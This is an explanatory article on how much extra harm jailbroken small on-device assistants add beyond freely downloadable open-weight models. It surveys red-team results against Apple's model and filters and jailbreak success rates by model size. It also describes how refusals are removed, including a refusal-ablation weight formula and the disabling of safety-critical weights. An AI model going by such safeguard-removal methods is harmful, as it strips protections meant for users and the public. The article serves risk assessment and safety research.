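# Marginal harm from jailbroken small on-device models compared with open-weight alternatives

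## Phone assistants and how their refusals are removed

Phones and laptops now ship with small AI models that refuse harmful requests. A cleverly worded prompt can get around these refusals, and someone able to edit the model can remove them. Stronger models with no refusals are already free to download, so the relevant measure is marginal harm, meaning the harm that occurs with the phone's model available minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

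### Models that run on the device

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone or computer, where its weights are stored. Weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a model's size is usually given as their count in billions. Most well-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, run on a company's servers, and the phone only sends and receives text. An on-device model works without an internet connection, and the user's text can stay on the device.

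Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters. It handles many of the small tasks in Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, such as summarising notifications and rewriting text. In 2025 Apple also opened it to outside app developers. Apple (2025) lists summaries, text extraction and short dialogue among its strengths but says it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, Apple's staff advised against using the model for arithmetic, code or unchecked facts, and showed it describing a plain bagel as covered in toppings. The current version, AFM 3 Core, dates from June 2026 and is the same size. Apple reports that its graders preferred the new model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. Apple's most capable devices can also run a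 20-billion-parameter model.

Google's counterpart, Gemini Nano, runs inside AICore, a system service that Google's *About Android AICore* describes as available on Android 14 and higher. On both platforms, apps share the operating system's single copy of the model and send it text through an interface that the system controls.

Together the two platforms cover a few hundred million devices. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) puts Gemini Nano on over 140 million Android devices as of April 2026. The best figure for Apple is an outside estimate from RSAC, which runs the RSA security conference, that consumers held at least 200 million capable devices in December 2025. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* bases this on an industry estimate of 247 million iPhones shipped that year, most of them able to run Apple's model. The shipment figure leaves out Macs, iPads and iPhones from earlier years,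 so the true number of capable devices is probably a good deal higher.

Neither figure counts people who type requests to the model. Many owners will use it only through a button that shortens an email. The newest versions also start out on few phones. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, reported that Google listed only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4 in August 2026. By November, Google was bringing its wider Gemini Intelligence features to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27, according to Thirumalai (2026) in *Gemini Intelligence*.

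### Why these models are small

Memory sets the limit. A model has to fit into a phone's working memory alongside everything else the phone is doing, and a simple rule gives the space that its weights take up:

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 = bytes

A byte holds eight bits, so at 16 bits per weight, a common format for models on servers, 3 billion parameters need 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 gigabytes. That is half the memory of an expensive phone with 12 gigabytes, the minimum Google requires for its newest on-device features. Apple therefore uses quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 2 bits per weight, the same model needs 3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes, or 0.75 gigabytes.

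The real total is somewhat larger, because Apple uses 4 bits for each value in the table that turns pieces of words into numbers, and the model needs more memory to keep track of the text it is processing. The loss of quality is small. After compression and some extra training to repair the damage, Apple measured a drop of about 4.6% on a multilingual mathematics test and a gain of 1.5% on a test of general knowledge. These figures are for the 2025 model. Apple says the 2026 version is heavily compressed but doesn't give the number of bits.

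A phone cannot hold a server model, because by the same arithmetic a model with 200 billion parameters would take 50 gigabytes even when compressed to 2 bits per parameter.

### Safety tuning and system filters

After its main training run, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety tuning is further training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Developers often use human feedback for this. People compare different replies to the same request, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. If these people prefer a refusal whenever someone asks for help with a weapon, the model learns to refuse such requests. Apple trained its on-device model first on example answers and then with human feedback. It also removed unsafe material from the text used in the main training run.

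The operating system adds its own filters outside the model, which Apple calls guardrails. One check can stop a harmful prompt before the model answers it, and another can block a harmful reply even if the prompt passed the first check. In either case the app receives an error message instead of text. The safety engineer in Apple's talk compared the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. By 2026 Apple was using separate guardrail models for different languages.

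In June 2025, the security company CyCraft tested the model and its filters together on a pre-release version of Apple's software. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports the results of 2,280 jailbreak prompts collected from published research. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a refusal or harmless answer, and an error returned by the filters counted as 1. Apple's system scored 99.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about the same size from Meta, scored 92.9%. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download, run and modify its weights. Much of Apple's score came from the filters, which stopped most of the attacks before the model had produced any reply.

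Prompts written specifically for Apple's system worked better. CyCraft had an attacking AI model take 50 harmful requests and keep rewording them based on the system's responses. Thirteen of the 50 runs ended in technically detailed replies that someone could misuse, and five more ended in borderline ones. CyCraft's reviewers judged the replies by hand and described the 13 as not overtly harmful, so 26% is a loose upper bound on real failures. Someone who pastes in a well-known jailbreak will probably see an error message, but someone who patiently rewords a request will sometimes get an answer. RSAC researchers later got past the model and its filters in 76% of 100 trials, using a technique that Apple has since hardened its systems against.

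### Jailbreaks, and whether small models resist them less well

People can remove a model's refusals, or uncensor it, by using a jailbreak or by changing the model's weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer what it learned to refuse, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

Some jailbreaks put the request inside a story or give the model a role to play, some present the request as hypothetical, and others disguise the wording so that it no longer resembles the requests the model was trained to refuse. The user has to supply the jailbreak again in each new conversation, and on a phone it has to get past the filters as well as the model.

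Jailbreak prompts appear to work more often on small models than on large ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, November 2026), which covers twelve models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests in plain form and then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The requests were split evenly among five groups: cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and material bordering on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated judge decided whether each reply complied with the request, and one person rechecked a tenth of the replies.

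The table gives Pal's results for the ten open-weight models. The last column is the share of replies to the jailbreak prompts that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Success, plain request | Success, with jailbreak | Confused replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
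| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% |

In the Qwen family, the jailbreak success rate falls from 70.8% for the smallest model to 12.6% for the largest, and it falls with size at nearly the same rate in the Llama family. The jailbreak templates had a broadly similar effect on all the models, multiplying the odds of a harmful answer by between 6 and 18. The small models' rates were so high mostly because they already gave harmful answers more often without a template.

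Two models break the pattern. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was jailbroken less than half as often as the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Mixtral-8x7B did far worse than expected for a model with 47 billion parameters. It is a sparse model that uses only about 13 billion of them at a time, and by that count it roughly fits the pattern. But it is also the oldest model in the set, so dated safety tuning could explain the result equally well.

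There are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap. Pal ran the small models at 4 bits per weight on a free GPU in Google's cloud and reached the large ones through commercial services, with different sampling settings, and never ran one model both ways to measure the effect. The judge's ratings also matched the human checker's least often on the models that were jailbroken most often. As a stress test, Pal subtracted every confused reply from the success rates. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini then averaged about 40% and the large ones about 16%, so the gap shrinks but remains. Pal considers Phi-3.5-mini's lead over the other small models the least certain finding, but the same subtraction leaves its rate at 16.2%, less than half that of any other small model.

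Other studies give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of jailbreak on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters and three of 13 to 14 billion. The average success rate fell from 43.8% on the smaller version of Llama-2 to 32.7% on the larger one, and from 58.9% to 38.4% for Qwen1.5, but it rose from 55.3% to 63.9% for Vicuna. These are old models. The choice of attack matters at least as much as model size. One automated method, AutoDAN, succeeded more than 98% of the time against each of the seven small models.

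Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested jailbreaks on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models tended to resist better, but with so few models the trend could easily be chance (a rank correlation of −0.64, p = 0.12). The success rate also depended heavily on how success was defined. An AI judge found at least some harmful content in 29.1% of replies but rated only 2.6% as giving usable harmful content without heavy caveats or missing detail. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated the judge against human ratings, and in a preliminary check a non-expert human found much lower rates of harm.

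Llama-3.2-3B appears in three of these tests, with very different results. It fell about 7 points short of a perfect score in CyCraft's test, produced some harmful content for 30.8% of Niloy and Rahaman's prompts, and carried out 53.8% of Pal's jailbreak requests. The prompts and scoring differed each time, so comparisons within one study are much more informative than any single percentage. None of the three studies that compare models by size included Apple's model or Gemini Nano. Judging by the open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, a phone's model is probably fairly easy to jailbreak on its own, and much of the protection comes from the filters around it.

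### Changing the weights

Editing the weights is more thorough. Someone can train the model further on examples of compliance, or find and alter the weights that its refusals depend on. The altered model then answers requests without a special prompt, and so does any copy of it.

In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (October 2026), Karamat and Chamon studied how little of a model has to change to remove its refusals. They switched off weights in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 that mattered a great deal for refusing harmful requests but much less for ordinary tasks. After they disabled 0.19% of the model, roughly 13 million weights, it stopped refusing 53% of plain harmful requests. Its score on a short test of general ability barely fell, from 52.2% to 51.6%. Disabling 2.95% raised the share of harmful requests it no longer refused to 91%, but lowered its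 ability score more noticeably, to 47.1%.

The measure is crude because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply would help no one. Llama-2 also dates from 2023, and newer safety tuning may hold up better. Karamat and Chamon were mainly interested in hardware faults that corrupt a model in a device's memory, and they simulated the changes without showing that a physical attack could make them. The result is still discouraging for anyone trying to prevent uncensoring, because this model's refusals depended heavily on a small set of weights, and changing those weights did little other damage to the model.

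All of this requires readable weights, because someone must open the model as a set of numbers, work out which ones to change, and run the edited copy. A jailbreak only requires a way to enter text. Apple appears to let users and apps reach its model only through the system's interface, without access to the weights. RSAC inferred this from outside the company and qualifies it with "as far as we can determine".

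Apple made a notable exception for the 2025 generation of its systems by letting developers train adapters, small add-ons that teach the model a new skill while its original weights stay fixed. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* shows that the toolkit included a copy of the base model, which developers could run on a Mac with enough memory or on a Linux machine. To get it, they only had to join Apple's developer programme and agree to the terms. The iPhone's filters would presumably not apply on a Linux machine. Apple has since closed this route for newer models. The toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems or later, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, confirms that support for adapters has ended. Developers who downloaded the older model may still have copies of it.

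On Android, withholding the phone's own copy protects less, because the base of Gemini Nano 4 is Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

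## How marginal harm is measured

Suppose someone jailbreaks the assistant on their phone and uses it to write a fraudulent email that costs the victim $500. The total harm done with the assistant includes the full $500, but the marginal harm is zero if the same person would otherwise have written an equally convincing email with a free model on a laptop. If they would have given up, the marginal harm is $500. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the jailbreak, so marginal harm is always an estimate.

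### A sum over people

To estimate marginal harm for a whole population, take every person who might attempt a harmful task, work out the following quantity for each of them, and add up the results:

(chance of success with the jailbroken assistant available − chance of success without it) × severity

Severity is the harm one success does, measured in money, injuries or whatever unit suits the task. The difference in brackets is the assistant's uplift, or how much it raises that person's chance of success, and it can be negative.

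A person's chance of success without the assistant depends on what they would use instead, which might be a strong open-weight model, a search engine or nothing. The same answer from the same assistant can therefore increase the harm one person does and reduce the harm another does. Someone who could jailbreak their assistant but keeps using a better tool has the same chance of success either way, so they add nothing to the total marginal harm.

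In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt the same harmful task. Of these, 900 use a strong open-weight model, which gives each a 3% chance of success, and 100 use web search, which gives each a 0.2% chance. The expected number of successes is 900 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.002 = 27.2. Then a jailbroken phone assistant becomes available, which gives each person who uses it a 0.5% chance.

| Invented scenario | Use strong open model (3%) | Use jailbroken assistant (0.5%) | Use web search (0.2%) | Expected successes |
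|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbroken assistant | 900 | 0 | 100 | 27.2 |
| The web-search users switch to it | 900 | 100 | 0 | 27.5 |
| 100 open-model users switch as well | 800 | 200 | 0 | 25.0 |

If only the web-search users switch, they do better than before, and total expected successes rise by 0.3. If 100 of the open-model users also switch, they do worse than before, and the total falls to 2.2 below where it started. Twelve of them would be enough to cancel the 0.3 increase. When all 100 switch, expected successes with the assistant rise from 0.5 to 1, so an investigator who counted only incidents involving phone assistants would conclude that harm had doubled when it had fallen.

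The fall of 2.2 expected successes depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that people who give up the stronger model for the phone assistant don't go back to it after failing. If they did, most of the reduction would disappear. The second is that the number of people stays fixed at 1,000. If having the assistant available led more people to try, each of them would add 0.005 expected successes, and 440 of them would cancel the fall.

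### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

In real cases, the numbers have to be estimated from evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for gathering it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote about marginal risk, which is marginal harm estimated in advance, and asked how much misuse open-weight models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

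When a phone assistant's model is assessed, open-weight models become part of the baseline, meaning what people already have. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the one they used, including hypothetical ones, though people disagree about whether a fair baseline should include existing AI models.

The first step is threat identification, in which an analyst specifies the type of misuse, who would attempt it, how they would do it, and what resources they have. "Misuse of a jailbroken phone assistant" is too broad to assess. A fraudster who wants phishing emails and an attacker who hijacks the model on a stranger's phone have different aims and alternatives, so each needs a separate estimate.

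*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, offers some help with describing the attacker. It sorts potential users of open-weight models into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools to well-resourced actors comparable to a developer's own team. A phone assistant is most likely to matter to ordinary users, since anyone able to retrain a model can choose a better one. But ordinary users have alternatives too, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a strong model once and publish the result.

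Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that evaluators should write down their assumptions about the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan. Otherwise two teams can test the same model with different attackers in mind and get results that aren't comparable.

The analyst then describes the world without the model, beginning with the existing risk, which is the misuse that would happen anyway. For phishing, this includes emails that people write by hand or with other AI models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) puts the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in the thousands.

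Existing defences that limit the damage, such as spam filters and fraud laws, are a separate step. A spam filter examines the email itself, so it lowers the chance of success whichever tool wrote it. Apple's filters around its on-device model affect only people who use the assistant, so they belong in the first term of the formula. If an analyst starts from a success rate measured with those filters switched on, deducting for them again would count them twice.

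After that, the analyst needs evidence that the model adds to what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open-weight model that can provide accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information is on the public internet, so the model's answers alone are not evidence of marginal harm. Jailbreak success rates, such as those Pal and RSAC measured, don't provide this evidence either, because they show only how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. To estimate marginal harm, someone would have to compare how well people do a harmful task using the jailbroken assistant with how well similar people do it using the tools they would otherwise use.

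Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for security flaws, because attackers already had software for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open-weight model. They made this judgement in February 2024, and it would need redoing for today's much stronger models.

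They considered the marginal risk substantial for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open-weight image models made the job much easier for non-experts once someone had adapted the models to a particular person. Many of these models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. A small model can therefore add a lot of harm if the older tools were too difficult for most people to use.

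The fifth step is to ask how easily society can defend itself against the harm the model adds. A developer cannot recall or repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but Apple can change its phone assistant with a software update. According to Fox News, it did so in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 after RSAC reported its attack. The harm a particular jailbreak adds can therefore shrink over time, at least on phones whose owners install the updates.

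Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For phone assistants, these include how many people know where to find an uncensored model and how quickly the phones' own models will improve.

Few studies cover all of this. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be sound, but cannot by itself show that open-weight models increase the risk to society. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools. The framework has no step for weighing benefits, so a finding of low marginal risk is not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model.

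### The US government's definition

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a narrower definition in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It defined marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights add compared with closed models or other technologies, and it set three conditions for marginal risk. The risk must be greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from search engines, other non-AI technology and lesser AI models (NTIA's example is models with fewer than 10 billion parameters). And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

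By this definition, Apple's 3-billion-parameter model would be part of the baseline. NTIA was considering whether the government should restrict large open-weight models, so its test does not apply directly to a small assistant whose weights Apple does not release. The condition about future releases applies most easily. If people can already do something equally well with a model they can download, the assistant adds nothing for anyone who would actually download that model.

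NTIA also warned against relying too heavily on the comparison, arguing that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this kind of analysis before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous malicious users could make the model and how much risk it would add beyond that of models already available.

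An attacker with the weights could remove the model's refusals, so Wallace and colleagues did this themselves. They assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. With careful adjustment, this did little damage to its general abilities.

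They also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it practised using a web browser and answering specialist questions, including ones where it had to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

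The biology tests compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices enough uplift to create a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 therefore checked absolute risk, and the comparison with the open-weight models checked marginal risk.

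The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests. On the fourth, which covers practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, it scored one point higher. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, mostly by small margins. It matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in published protocols, and was within the margin of error of all three other open-weight models on long questions about creating biological threats. It had a clear lead only on a new test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, though no model reached the score of a strong human expert on that test. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek.

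The hacking results were weaker. gpt-oss scored below o3 on the challenges, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. These results date from mid-2025 and don't show what current models can do. Wallace and colleagues compared hacking performance only with o3, so their direct evidence about what gpt-oss added beyond existing open-weight models is limited to biology.

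They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability and that its marginal risk was small. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the "High" level even after the harmful training. OpenAI then released the weights.

The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's already small lead over other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same harmful training, and they ran most of the tests on them without a browser. With the same training and a browser, those models would probably have scored higher.

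A more serious difficulty is that the baseline changed during the study. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the testers at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and their scores allowed OpenAI to say that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have had a larger marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues criticise the approach for relying on "a moving target". Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level without any single one adding much, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

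Özcan and colleagues also object that the decision had no external oversight, which is only partly fair because OpenAI did ask outsiders to review its methods. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. But METR was not asked to judge whether the release was a good idea. OpenAI also told METR that it had set in advance the scores at which it would rate the model "High", but it did not share them with METR or publish them.

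The study also covers only part of the formula. It uses test scores as a proxy for people's chances of success, and it doesn't estimate how many people would use gpt-oss or what they would use otherwise. This gap is tolerable for gpt-oss, because people who switch between models of about equal ability gain or lose little. It matters far more for a phone assistant, where the result depends on how many users would otherwise have had something better. A phone version of the test could leave out the extra training in biology and hacking, at least for Apple's current model, because someone who can reach the model only through Apple's interface can get past its refusals but cannot teach it anything new.

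## What a small model can do once it stops refusing

The chance that someone succeeds with a jailbroken assistant depends on what its model can do once it complies. A model of 2 to 4 billion parameters can write a threatening message or a simple scam email. It does much worse at long technical work, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### Removing refusals adds no knowledge

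A language model learns most of what it knows in its main training run, and safety tuning mainly changes which requests it will answer. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot add facts to them. Someone who edits the weights could teach the model new material, as Wallace and colleagues did when they trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking. But the common ways of removing refusals add very little knowledge or none.

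Refusal ablation involves none. Someone runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and records its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, r, that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. They then replace each weight matrix W that feeds into the model's running computation with

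W′ = W − r(rᵀW) ÷ ‖r‖²

This removes the part of W's output that points along r and leaves the rest unchanged. The model loses its main internal signal for refusing but gains no new capabilities.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ablated nine models to stop them refusing and gave them the same knowledge tests before and after. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in biology, chemistry or computer security.

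### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The toolkit measures the safety gap, which is the difference in a model's dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI applied it to five sizes of Llama-3 (1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and five of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion).

An ideal test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiplied two simpler measurements:

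score = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

The knowledge questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless but cover background relevant to weapons and hacking. The toolkit records whichever letter from A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse doesn't affect the result. For the second measurement, each model received 1,111 dangerous requests written by another AI model, and an automated judge decided whether the model being tested complied.

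The table shows the biology results, with scores calculated from the published rates. "Fine-tuned" means Dombrowski and colleagues trained the model further on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the team could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama.

| Model | Knowledge | Complied, original | Score, original | Score, fine-tuned | Score, ablated |
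|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
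| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

With fine-tuning, the gap for Llama grows from 0.32 at 1 billion parameters to 0.65 at 405 billion. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale. That is right as a general trend, but the gap dips slightly at 70 billion because that model already complied with 18% of the requests.

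The gap between a small model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap is negative, at −0.15, because the original model had few safeguards to remove, already complying with about three quarters of the dangerous requests, and the harmful training mostly made it worse at everything. The score after removal is a better guide to marginal harm, and it rises with model size in both families under ablation.

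Even that score probably overstates what the small models can do. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so Llama-3.2-3B's 66% in biology is 41 points above chance, while the 405-billion-parameter model's 85% is 60 points above. In computer security, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 40%, against 62% for the largest model. Picking the right answer is also much easier than writing a correct set of instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their score will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones on the test.

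Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the quality of ordinary answers, especially in the small models, while ablation barely changed it at any size. Another model graded replies to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning cut the quality score of Llama-3.2-3B from 89% to 74% and that of the 1-billion-parameter model from 80% to 58%, while the 405-billion-parameter model lost only 5 points. After ablation, Llama-3.2-3B still scored 87%. The multiple-choice tests did not show this damage from fine-tuning.

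Refusals can also disappear by accident. Llama-3.2-3B went from complying with 3% of the dangerous biology requests to 66% after training on 1,000 examples with harmless replies, some of which were refusals.

These figures apply best to someone who has the weights. A person limited to the phone's interface has to rely on jailbreak prompts, which may produce worse answers. In Niloy and Rahaman's jailbreak tests, for instance, the judge rated few of the harmful replies as usable.

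### Scores of phone-sized models in 2026

The Llama and Qwen models in that study date from 2024, and small models have improved a lot since. Google built Gemini Nano 4 on the two smallest members of its Gemma 4 family, E2B and E4B, which use roughly 2 and 4 billion parameters at a time. The next table compares them with the largest Gemma 4 model and the 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation. The figures come from Google DeepMind's model card, except for the last row, which comes from the company's Gemma 4 web page.

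| Test | E2B | E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 60.0% | 69.4% | 85.2% | 67.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4% | 58.6% | 84.3% | 42.4% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 80.0% | 29.1% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 633 | 940 | 2150 | 110 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
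| Customer-service tasks using tools (τ²-bench Retail) | 29.4% | 57.5% | 86.4% | 6.6% |

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes E2B as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. The comparison slightly favors E2B because the Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning before answering and the older model did not. E2B is well ahead of the older model in programming and mathematics but 7.6 points behind on MMLU Pro, which depends more on stored facts. That fits the idea that a small model can learn to reason better but has limited room for facts.

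None of these tests measures hazardous knowledge. For biology, medical exam questions are a rough substitute. In *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running models locally, E4B answered 74.1% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, when it reasoned first, taking about 25 seconds per question. It scored 58.7% on a second medical test. For hacking, the closest substitute in the table is the programming scores, which suggest that the model can write short programs but fails on about half of the harder problems.

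The Safety Gap results for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters probably understate what a new phone's model knows, and those for 7 or 8 billion may be closer. E4B is still far behind Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download. Apple's model is harder to place because Apple mostly publishes comparisons with its own earlier models.

### Where small models stop

Serious misuse usually takes many steps, and exam questions don't show whether a model can complete them. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested this by giving 17 models 30 harmless office-style tasks in six tiers of difficulty. Sixteen of the models were open-weight, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.

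In the lowest tier, the model follows instructions without any tools. Successive tiers require it to use one tool, pass the result of one tool to another, choose its next step based on a result, and combine several sources while recovering from conflicts between them. The top tier requires planning over up to ten steps while keeping to constraints throughout. The tools search and compare records in a small fixed database, so internet outages or changes can't affect the runs. A run succeeds only if the final answer is right and the model took the required steps without doing anything forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

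| Model | No tools | One tool | Two in sequence | Choosing a branch | Combining sources | Long planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44% | 68% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Granite 4 3B | 84% | 80% | 56% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 72% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68% | 96% | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92% | 76% | 72% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 96% | 72% | 59% | 32% | 0% |
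| GPT-5 | 80% | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% |

Small models do well on tasks that need up to two tools in sequence, but their performance drops sharply after that. No open-weight model of any size reliably passed even 60% of runs in the top three tiers. Gemma 4 E4B, the closest match to a phone's model, passes 96% of runs with one tool, 32% when it has to choose a branch, and 4% when it has to combine sources.

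Small errors adding up would explain only part of E4B's failure on long planning runs. If it got each step right 96% of the time and the steps were independent, it would complete ten steps in a row about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), but it completed none of the long runs. Keeping track of constraints over many steps seems to be a separate difficulty, which GPT-5 also had, with a 10% success rate.

Size predicted the results poorly. Apart from GPT-5, the model best at combining sources had 4 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral did worse than the 8-billion version in every tier. Some failures were easy to fix. On one long task, the 8-billion Ministral kept working out an answer without submitting it. Telling it that it must submit raised its success from none of five runs to all five, but the same instruction didn't help the four other models that Karmakar and Chatterjee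 tried. A determined user could therefore get somewhat more out of a small model than the table shows.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because there are only five tasks per tier and no human comparison. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its row is weak evidence of what today's strongest models can do. But the drop after two steps appears in every small model in the table, and a person using one for a complicated project would have to do most of the planning and checking.

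### Harms that need little skill and harms that need a lot

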